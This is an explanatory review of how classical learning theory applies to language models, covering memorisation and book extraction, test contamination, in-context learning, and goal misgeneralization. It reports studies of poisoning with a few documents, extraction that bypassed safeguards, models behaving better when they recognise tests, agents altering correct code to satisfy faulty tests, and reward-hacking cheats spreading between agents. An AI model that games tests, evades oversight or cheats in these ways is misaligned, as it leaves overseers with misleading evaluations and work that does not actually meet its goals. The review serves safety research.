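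Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by estimating how much each training example affects accuracy on each test example. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that their results supported the theory for images and that another study supported it for language tasks. However, the survey finds it unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model deal with new combinations of rare features.

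Feldman's theorem concerns labels, and a model can learn the facts in a text without storing its wording. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) trained language models on documents about invented events and asked them questions about those events. The models did not always learn the facts and copy the text under the same conditions. They learned more from documents in varied styles than from compact lists of the same facts. The need to remember rare facts therefore does little to justify a model's reciting whole pages.

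### How many bits a model can hold

A model that completes a sentence from its training data may have memorised it or may simply be good at predicting English. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two with a reference model that stands for the general pattern. A model that gives a text the probability p can compress it to about −log₂ p bits. For a given text:

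unintended memorization = bits needed with the reference model alone − bits needed with both models

Suppose the reference model gives a passage a probability of 2⁻¹⁵⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻²⁰. The trained model holds 130 bits about that passage. If both models give the passage a high probability, for example because it is a simple sum, the difference is close to zero and the trained model's success counts as generalisation.

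To measure how much a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on random strings, which have no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As they added strings, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.9 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. Across models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the limit only from about 3.5 to 3.8. Double descent began when the information in the training data exceeded this limit, so the interpolation threshold can be expressed in bits.

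Estimates other than 3.6 have been reported. Song and Ye used the same method and got about 0.8. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits for earlier work. All such measurements are lower bounds, since a different training run might get the model to store more.

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter:

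capacity: 8 billion × 3.6 ≈ 29 billion bits

capacity per training token: 29 billion ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.002 bits

This model can't have stored more than a tiny part of its training text. But 0.002 bits is an average, and a model may use far more capacity on some passages than on others. Suppose exact storage takes 3 bits per token beyond what general knowledge of the language supplies. A 100,000-token book then takes 300,000 bits, so 1 percent of the model's capacity could hold about 960 such books. Together they would make up less than 0.001 percent of the training text.

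Real models memorise unevenly, mainly because some passages occur many times on the web. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao et al., 2025) reports that models trained on data containing duplicates produced about ten times as much memorised text as models trained on data with the duplicates removed. Memorisation also rises more than proportionally with the number of copies. Developers who repeat scarce text on purpose can expect a similar effect.

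### How much text researchers have recovered

The totals can be large even when the rates are small. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports more than 30 million distinct 50-token sequences of training text in the output of GPT-Neo, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover copyrighted books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. The table gives the share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that each model reproduced nearly word for word in one run.

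| Model | Share of the book | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

These are extreme cases. The researchers mostly chose books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised, and most of their attempts still recovered 10 percent of a book or less. The settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank them. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, and its 4 percent may reflect its safeguards more than the contents of its weights.

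Measures of memorisation that count only exact copies find less of it than measures that also count near copies. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, could extract 1.42 percent of Wikipedia sequences exactly from the open model OLMo 2 32B, but 2.57 percent if they allowed a few differences. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found that open models also repeat examples from their post-training. Some outputs differed from a training question only in a few numbers. When the researchers compared meanings instead of strings, they found at least ten times as many matches. Comparing meanings catches copies that string matching misses, but makes accidental matches more likely, since two independently written maths exercises can be very similar.

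### When a copy is evidence of memorization

Reproducing a text does not by itself prove memorization. A capable model will repeat any sentence a user asks it to, even one that was not in its training data. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a less obvious example involving an earlier method, which searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given text and treats success as a sign of memorization. The method worked on a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also worked on a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

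Cooper and colleagues therefore compare training text with similar text that the model can't have seen. They gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. With continuations of ten tokens, the model exactly reproduced 7.5 percent of the older passages and about 1.8 percent of the newer ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could be ordinary prediction. With continuations of 50 tokens, it reproduced 0.74 percent of the older passages and only one of the newer ones, which turned out not to be new.

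The comparison also works with probabilities. Each passage gets a score, which is the probability that the model continues it exactly. With N unseen passages for comparison:

p = (1 + number of unseen passages with at least as high a score) / (N + 1)

A passage that ranks above all 5,000 unseen passages has p = 1/5,001, or about 0.02 percent. If the unseen passages are comparable, a test that labels a passage memorized only when it ranks this high will mislabel another unseen passage at most 0.02 percent of the time.

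For single books, the researchers compared each book with a later one by the same author. They removed quotations from older works, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe in a recent *Hunger Games* novel, and used the highest score in the later book as the threshold. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A probability of 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens is equivalent to about 38 percent per token, which is hard for a model to sustain on a novel it wasn't trained on.

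By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 percent of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost none of a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. Much of this text would never appear in practice. A continuation with a probability of 10⁻²¹ takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce with 95 percent confidence. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, the model would reproduce only 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly. A privacy or copyright claim about outputs should use the 12.3 percent figure, and a claim about what the weights contain should use the 68.5 percent figure.

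Cooper and colleagues disagree with Morris and colleagues about what extraction proves. Morris and colleagues found that once the dataset was large enough, models completed training passages no more often than test passages, and concluded that all the successful completions came from generalisation. Cooper and colleagues answer that hidden near-copies may have contaminated the test passages, and that a negative result for one extraction procedure doesn't show that others would fail. The two sets of results are compatible, because Morris and colleagues had carefully removed duplicates from their data, while popular books probably occur in training data in many copies and quotations. Extracting long passages of a particular novel is very strong evidence of memorisation, though extracting short, ordinary text is only weak evidence.

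### Does a large dataset dilute a few bad examples?

Diluting particular passages with more training data does help keep a model from repeating them. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the pretraining data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, repeating each item up to 256 times. For the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the items less than models trained on 100 billion. Models could also forget text that appeared only early in training. The researchers therefore recommend using larger datasets and placing sensitive text early.

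Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of malicious documents needed to plant a hidden behaviour stayed nearly constant as models and their training data grew. This result counts against the view of some people who extend the reasoning above to sabotage and expect a huge dataset to dilute the effect of a few malicious documents.

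One possible reason for the difference is that a planted behaviour responds to a cue that ordinary text doesn't contain, so training on the rest of the data does little to remove it. For deliberate poisoning, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data, so a developer who checks only that suspicious text makes up a tiny share is checking the wrong quantity.

### "Just memorised"

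Critics sometimes dismiss a good test result by saying that the model memorised the answers. They can be right even when the model has very little capacity per training token. The answer key to 10,000 four-option questions contains only 20,000 bits, less than a millionth of what the 8-billion-parameter model could hold. The capacity calculation therefore can't rule out memorisation of a particular test's answers, although it does show that a model's general command of language is not a store of copied sentences.

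Testing on new questions gives better evidence, because if a model does equally well on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, memorised answers can't explain its performance. Wei and colleagues cite a study in which language models did better on datasets published before their training cutoff than on later ones, which suggests that leaked questions do raise scores.

Some safety arguments don't depend on whether an answer is memorised. Accurate instructions for making a poison are just as dangerous if the model copied them from a training document. Whether the model memorised its answers does matter when someone wants to predict how it will handle a problem nobody has written about, such as designing a new poison.

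### Contaminated tests

Researchers call a test contaminated when its questions have leaked into the training data. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured how contamination affects scores in models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. In models trained on about as much text per parameter as Chinchilla, even minor contamination inflated the scores. With more than five times as much text, models could forget test questions that had appeared 144 times in training. Many current models are trained on at least that much text per parameter, so a leak early in pretraining may do little to inflate their scores.

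This reassurance is weaker for post-training, which comes last and uses much less data. Xiong and colleagues describe a study of coding models in which most examples memorised during fine-tuning stayed memorised after reinforcement learning. The study found little sign that models memorise the reinforcement learning data, but Barbero and colleagues found open models that repeat such data.

These experiments concern tests of knowledge and skill, but safety tests can leak into training data in the same way. Suppose developers train a model on a published list of harmful requests, each with a suitable refusal. The model might then refuse 98 percent of the published requests but only 90 percent of newly written ones. The published test would show a failure rate of 2 percent when the real rate was 10 percent. Developers can check for this as Cooper and colleagues do for books, by comparing the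 results with those on new material that is otherwise as similar as possible.

New prompts won't expose every kind of contamination. Training data may also include papers and discussions about how safety tests work, and a model could learn from these to recognise the style of a test without memorising any of its questions. If it then behaves better in tests, old and new prompts will give the same results, so testers would also need prompts that look like ordinary use.

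## Does a model stop learning when its weights are fixed?

A model's weights stop changing when training ends, but its behaviour can keep changing because every answer depends on the text in the prompt. Examples, feedback and other agents' work in the prompt can teach a model a new task or lead it to break rules that it followed in testing. The classical intuition that a model stops learning after training is true only of its weights, so it doesn't support the conclusion that the model will behave in use as it did in testing.

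### One function, many inputs

In the classical picture, developers train a model, test it and then use it as a fixed function. This suits a classifier that receives one photograph at a time, since the first photograph has no effect on how it classifies the second.

A language model also computes a fixed function, but its input includes the whole conversation so far, called the context. How the model answers questions can change whenever the context does, even though the function stays the same, so tests with an empty context may be a poor guide to the model's behaviour after hours of work.

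OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), showed how much context can matter. It compared prompts with only an instruction, with one worked example, and with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, GPT-3 scored 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0 respectively. Across 42 benchmarks, performance rose faster with model size when the prompt included examples.

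Learning from a list of examples is only a small part of what models do in context. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) places it in a range from basic language skills to flexible use of new information, and notes that theory has mostly covered the simple case. An AI agent's context may now hold its own earlier actions, the output of its tools, messages from other agents and notes from previous tasks.

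### Copying and recognising tasks

Transformers use context through attention heads, components that compute how much information each token takes from each earlier token. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs", the head makes "Dursley" more likely to come next.

According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), induction heads form during a short phase of training in which models also become better at using earlier text. The researchers compared a model's predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* from before and after this phase. Afterwards, the model was worse at predicting a token if the preceding token had earlier been followed by a different one, as expected from a mechanism that copies earlier text. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025)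 showed in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, in a simplified transformer, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length.

Copying can't explain how a model completes "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" with "late", because that word doesn't appear in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task. Adding that output to a model's computation can make the model perform the task without any examples.

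Yin and Steinhardt disabled either induction heads or function-vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters and measured accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads that weren't also strong function-vector heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads. The earlier work had instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and induction heads mattered more for that. They also found that some function-vector heads started out as induction heads, so copying may be a step towards the more abstract mechanism.

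### Attention as a step of gradient descent

In some cases, attention does the same calculation as ordinary training. Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), each an input x with its output y, and asks for the output when x = 3. One way to answer is to fit the line y = wx by gradient descent, starting from w = 0 and using half the sum of the squared errors as the loss:

slope of the loss at w = 0: (0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2 = −10

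new w with step size 0.2: 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2

prediction: 2 × 3 = 6

Linear attention is a simplified form of attention that leaves out a step called softmax, which turns the scores for earlier tokens into positive weights that add up to one. It can score each example by multiplying its x by the x in the question, and then use the scores to add up the y values:

scores: 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6

prediction: 0.2 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 0.2 × 30 = 6

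The attention layer never calculates w, but both methods multiply the same numbers in a different order, so they agree for any step size. With a step of 0.1, both would give 3. The answer of 6 is correct only because 0.2 happens to be the right step for these two examples.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved the general version of this equivalence in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They also trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression problems and found that it learned almost exactly the weights from their proof, apart from a scaling factor. The match was less close for transformers with standard attention. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) explains the linear attention result by showing that, for such problems, the best possible single layer of linear attention carries out one step of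 gradient descent.

### Do real language models work this way?

These experiments show what a transformer can do after training only on regression problems. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) point out that this doesn't establish what a model learns from ordinary text. At the size of LLaMA-7B, an open language model, some of the weight matrices in the proof by von Oswald and colleagues would be more than 99.99 percent zeros. LLaMA-7B's actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero.

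Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same examples either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. The order of the examples doesn't affect full-batch gradient descent, but their order in the prompt strongly affected the model's answers, more than order did with order-sensitive variants of gradient descent. Prompting and fine-tuning also changed the probabilities of possible answers differently. On a news classification task, fine-tuning reached 42 percent accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69 percent, while in-context learning generally did better with few examples. The researchers could not test every part of the network, so a small model inside it might still learn by gradient descent. They concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent was an open hypothesis.

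A Bayesian account explains more easily why a few examples can be enough. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, propose that pretraining teaches a model many hidden "concepts", such as topics or tasks, that make a document coherent. The prompt then provides evidence about which concept applies:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

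Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against some unusual task, and each example in the prompt is four times as likely under that task as under the alternative. After five examples the odds are about even, and after ten they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour. The model's behaviour can therefore change abruptly even though each example adds the same amount of evidence.

Xie and colleagues tested their theory on a small artificial dataset, where both transformers and an older type of network learned in context. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends this Bayesian account to large language models. The account can be compatible with gradient descent, which would describe how the model might calculate what it infers.

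### Weight updates that never happen

Google researchers have shown that context acts like a change in the weights, whatever the mechanism. In a transformer, attention passes its output to a small network that first multiplies it by a matrix W. Suppose this output is a without the context and a + d with it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the smallest change to W with the same effect as the context is:

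ΔW = (W·d)·aᵀ / |a|²

With single numbers in place of vectors, let W = 6, a = 3 and d = 1. With the context, the network computes 6 × (3 + 1) = 24. The formula gives ΔW = 6 × 1 × 3 / 9 = 2. Without the context, the network with the changed weight also computes (6 + 2) × 3 = 24.

The computer never carries out this update. The formula also holds for any prompt, even in an untrained network, so it alone doesn't show that a model is learning anything useful. Better evidence comes from a small transformer trained on regression, whose implied updates closely resembled those from fine-tuning on the same examples. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to more realistic transformers, but again tested it only on simple regression.

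For any one token, a prompt has the same effect as some edit to the weights, though each token needs a different edit, so no single one reproduces a context exactly. Freezing the weights therefore doesn't keep a model's behaviour close to what testers saw.

### A learned optimizer with goals of its own?

If a model runs gradient descent internally, it seems to be a mesa-optimizer, the kind of learned optimizer that worried Hubinger. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, use exactly this word. They trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences of numbers, each generated by a different random rule. The trained models behaved as if they fitted a small predictive model Φ to the sequence so far, by reducing:

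L(Φ) = ½ Σ |next item − Φ × current item|²

The finding supports part of Hubinger's argument, because training for prediction produced an optimizer that nobody had built into these models. It also weakens the objection about repeated instructions, because training seems to have built a separate copy of the instructions for each step. Transformers with three and seven attention layers predicted about as well as three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm, respectively.

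These results don't show that the models have goals. The inner objective, squared prediction error on the current sequence, is nearly the same as the training objective, so there is little of the mismatch that Hubinger feared. The models also take no actions, and what they fit to one sequence is lost when the next begins. The researchers call their result a toy model and say that mesa-optimization outside such controlled settings needs more study.

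Evidence for the stronger claim would have to show a language model pursuing the same unintended objective across many unrelated contexts. In-context learning would be involved if the model used what it learned in each context to pursue that objective better. None of the studies of induction heads, function vectors or implicit updates tested for this.

### Feedback that makes answers worse

A model's behaviour can change after release even if the model has no goals of its own. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration. One copy of a model edited 23 college application essays over five rounds, while another copy scored them and suggested improvements. The researchers hired people to grade every version by the same criteria.

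With GPT-3.5 as both author and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The same model gave scores close to the humans' when it saw each essay without the conversation, so the shared history had distorted its judgement. When author and judge saw different amounts of history, the gap between the judge's scores and the humans' was no longer statistically significant. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, whose later essays did improve.

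*COBALT* (2026) gave models feedback from programming tests that were sometimes wrong. Even the latest models it tested often changed correct programs to satisfy incorrect tests.

### Bad examples in the prompt

Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad advice can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, and researchers found in 2025 that examples in the prompt can do the same. To study what makes this happen, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, put eight pieces of reckless advice, about either money or extreme sports, into the prompt of Gemini 3.1 Pro and then asked it 64 questions, many on unrelated subjects. In one condition the advice appeared as the assistant's own earlier answers, and in the other as documents to consult.

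| Advice in the prompt | Misaligned answers, all 64 questions | Misaligned answers, 35 unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, as the assistant's answers | About 30 points more than as documents | 28.6% |
| Finance, as documents | Under 1% | 1.1% |
| Sports, as the assistant's answers | About 32 points more than as documents | 31.4% |
| Sports, as documents | Under 1% | 1.4% |

The advice was the same in both conditions. Misaligned answers rose from 0 to 68 percent when the researchers added an instruction to continue in the style of the financial documents. On the Bayesian account, this may be because earlier answers are evidence about the kind of assistant speaking, while a document is mostly evidence about its author.

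The effect varies widely between models. Grok 4.1 showed smaller gaps of about 11 points for financial advice and 12.5 for false beliefs, and several other leading models showed none. Broad misalignment from a prompt is therefore a weakness of particular models rather than an automatic result of in-context learning, and developers can test for it.

### Long sessions and stored notes

Behaviour can also change without any deliberately bad examples. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that long conversations and reading shifted models' stated opinions, and that their tool choices shifted in the same direction. Contrary to intuition, such drift does not seem bound to keep growing. In the experiments in *Drift No More?* (2025), models' departures from users' instructions levelled off over many turns, and simple reminders of the goal reduced them.

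An agent may also inherit goal drift from another agent's context. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) asked agents to maximise profits in a simulated stock market. Recent models kept to that goal under pressure, but often abandoned it when given a context in which a weaker agent had already drifted. A test that starts every agent with a fresh context would miss this.

Stored notes can have larger effects, even when they come from ordinary work rather than an attacker. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested a programming agent, built on a large Qwen3-Coder model, before and after it received strategies distilled from its earlier tasks. With these notes, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 45 percent, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

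### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about agents that share their work, from 17 preregistered experiments. Agents worked on programming problems from ImpossibleBench, each with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. Their instructions forbade cheating and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

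When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that could read a record of their teammates' code, which marked each program as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating program marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest programs.

The cheat accounts for only part of the difference between 7 and 94 percent, because the team instructions also explained that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. Adding that one-sentence explanation raised cheating to 44 percent (30 of 68) among single agents who saw no one else's work. A later experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. Going from none to one raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1.

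Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, as a method to copy, or as both. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent, which supports the permission explanation. But 68 percent is still high, which suggests that the working code mattered too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Catching a cheat is therefore not enough if other agents can still read it.

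Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters grew from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds where honest agents stayed silent, but warnings from honest agents kept it at 12 percent. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Part of that gap could arise because some problems were easier to cheat on, which would produce both more cheats and more cheating neighbours.

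Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Its training may explain this, but Vaid tested only one Anthropic model. Another study found that the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the rates don't show how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary use.

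These results show that testing agents in isolation can be misleading. If 7 percent of agents cheat alone and 94 percent cheat after seeing an accepted cheat, the overall rate is about 16 percent when a tenth of agents see an accepted cheat and about 50 percent when half do. Testing more isolated agents would only measure the 7 percent more precisely. Vaid recommends letting agents see other agents' graded work during evaluations.

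### What fixed weights still guarantee

When a model's weights are fixed, the same context gives the same next-token probabilities, apart from small numerical differences. Developers can therefore replay a failure and find its cause by removing or changing one part of the context at a time. Liu and Vaid both used this method. When a failure comes from a change in the weights, its cause may be spread over billions of numbers that nobody can read.

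Fixed weights also mean that deleting the context removes whatever the model learned from it. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents who had never seen a cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent, so most of the difference disappeared. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem, though that problem may have been harder to cheat on.

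A reset doesn't make the model less susceptible, so the same context will produce the same behaviour again. It also removes only what the developers delete, so any remaining notes, shared code and messages can carry a bad habit into the next session, as they did for the agent that refused fewer harmful requests after reading its own strategies. If developers later train on transcripts of the model's work, the habit can enter the weights, where a fresh context won't remove it.

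## Do models fail outside their training data, and do values fail before skills?

Models often do worse on inputs unlike their training data, but they rarely lose all their competence, and some have solved problems that nobody had solved before. The intuition that competence ends where the training data end is therefore wrong as a general rule. Some safety researchers worry more about a model that keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Experiments with game-playing agents show that this can happen. Researchers don't yet know whether values usually fail before skills, and the answer probably depends on what training covered and how closely people supervise the model afterwards.

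### What the theory guarantees

The standard theory of distribution shift compares two domains, each with its own inputs and correct labels. A spam filter, for example, might learn from one group's email (the source domain) and then sort a new user's (the target domain). Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on the error of any classifier h from a class H. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is:

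target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + λ

D measures the distance between the domains. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree in the source domain and how often they disagree in the target domain. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can reach.

To prove this, let h* be the classifier that reaches λ. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate there is at most D higher than in the source domain, where it is at most the sum of their error rates. Adding these bounds gives the formula.

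If the source error is 5 percent, D is 30 percent and λ is 4 percent, the target error is at most 39 percent. This is only a ceiling, so the actual error could be as low as 4 percent or lower. For large networks the ceiling is usually useless. A class flexible enough to fit any labels, like Zhang and Bengio's networks, can contain two classifiers that agree on every source input and disagree on every new target input. D is then 100 percent, so the formula puts no limit on the target error.

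*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) showed that a learner with no labels from the target domain can't avoid these terms in the worst case. In one example, source points labeled 0 alternate closely along a line with target points labeled 1. The two sets of inputs look almost the same, but a learner that has seen only source labels gets nearly every target point wrong. The example proves that some shifts are disastrous, but only experiments can estimate how common they are.

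### What happened on new test sets

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built ImageNet-V2, a new test set for ImageNet, by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test set, a large drop for such a small change. But the models that did best on the original test set generally also did best on the new one.

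In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined this pattern in more than 3,000 models. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, using a scale that stretches out differences near 0 and 100 percent. A straight line explained 99.6 percent of the variation among 219 models for ImageNet-V2, and 98.4 percent of the variation for satellite images from later years. On CIFAR-10, simple methods such as logistic regression fell on the same line as deep networks, and changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line.

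On such a line, more accurate models also lose less accuracy. The stretched scale is measured in standard deviations of a normal distribution. If the shift lowers every model's score by 0.4 on that scale, a model with 80 percent accuracy drops to 67 percent, one with 90 percent drops to 81, and one with 95 percent drops to 89.

A high score on familiar data is good evidence of how well a model will handle some shifts in the data, but almost no evidence for others. In one dataset, models have to decide whether tissue samples from several hospitals contain tumours. Among models with 95 percent accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

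*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) assumes that a language model's performance on familiar data is linked to its performance on unfamiliar data, and removes that link statistically before comparing unfamiliar test sets with each other. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, still describe modern language models as brittle. They point out that the usual corrections adjust only for observable differences, so an unobserved difference can distort both training and testing. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a language model can face shifts in its goals, in how people interact with it and in the rule for scoring its answers, as well as in its inputs.

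### The tank story

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) tells a version of a well-known story in which researchers trained a neural network for the US Army to spot camouflaged tanks among trees. The network correctly classified photographs that the researchers had held back from training, but the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky used the story to warn that developers may believe they have given an AI one goal when it has learned another that merely coincided with it in training.

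The writer Gwern Branwen later searched for the story's origin. He found many versions with conflicting details but no report of the experiment, and concluded that it probably never happened as people tell it. The story may have started with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who remembered suggesting after a talk in the 1960s that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

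Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on the story being true, because similar failures have been documented. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, cites a 2018 study in which networks trained to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new ones from the same hospital. The tank story illustrates how held-back data can share a flaw with the training data, but models don't usually fail as completely as the one in the story.

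### Do networks only interpolate?

Taken literally, the stronger version of this intuition, that networks can only interpolate, or fill in gaps between their training examples, is wrong for almost any realistic task. Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, each consisting of 10,000 independent numbers. A new example falls within the training range on any one of those numbers with probability 999/1,001. The probability that it does so on all 10,000 is about two in a billion, so nearly every new example falls outside the training range on at least one number.

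A looser version of the claim is that models can recombine what people have written but can't go beyond it. Results in mathematics in 2026 count heavily against this, because nobody had the answers before, so the training data can't have contained them. In May, as The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 proposal about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao thought a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

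Most human proofs could also be called new combinations of known techniques, so describing these proofs that way gives no reassurance that a model can't devise an attack nobody has thought of. A better reason for caution in generalizing from these proofs is that mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a formal proof exactly, so developers can reward correct reasoning in training, which is much harder in fields such as law or military strategy.

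A model that does well on hard problems can still be unreliable on easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When the test required consistent answers across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average was 86 percent. A model's best performance is the right evidence for the most harm it could do, but whether to trust it with a routine job should depend on how it does when small details change.

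### The right skills and the wrong goal

Hubinger's example of a coin at the right edge of the screen comes from experiments. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end, avoiding enemies and obstacles as competently as before.

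This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. An agent whose skills had failed would have died or got stuck. Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralization could be more dangerous than a failure of skills, because an agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach very bad outcomes.

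Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much better at reaching randomly placed coins, and more variety helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 percent of a level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

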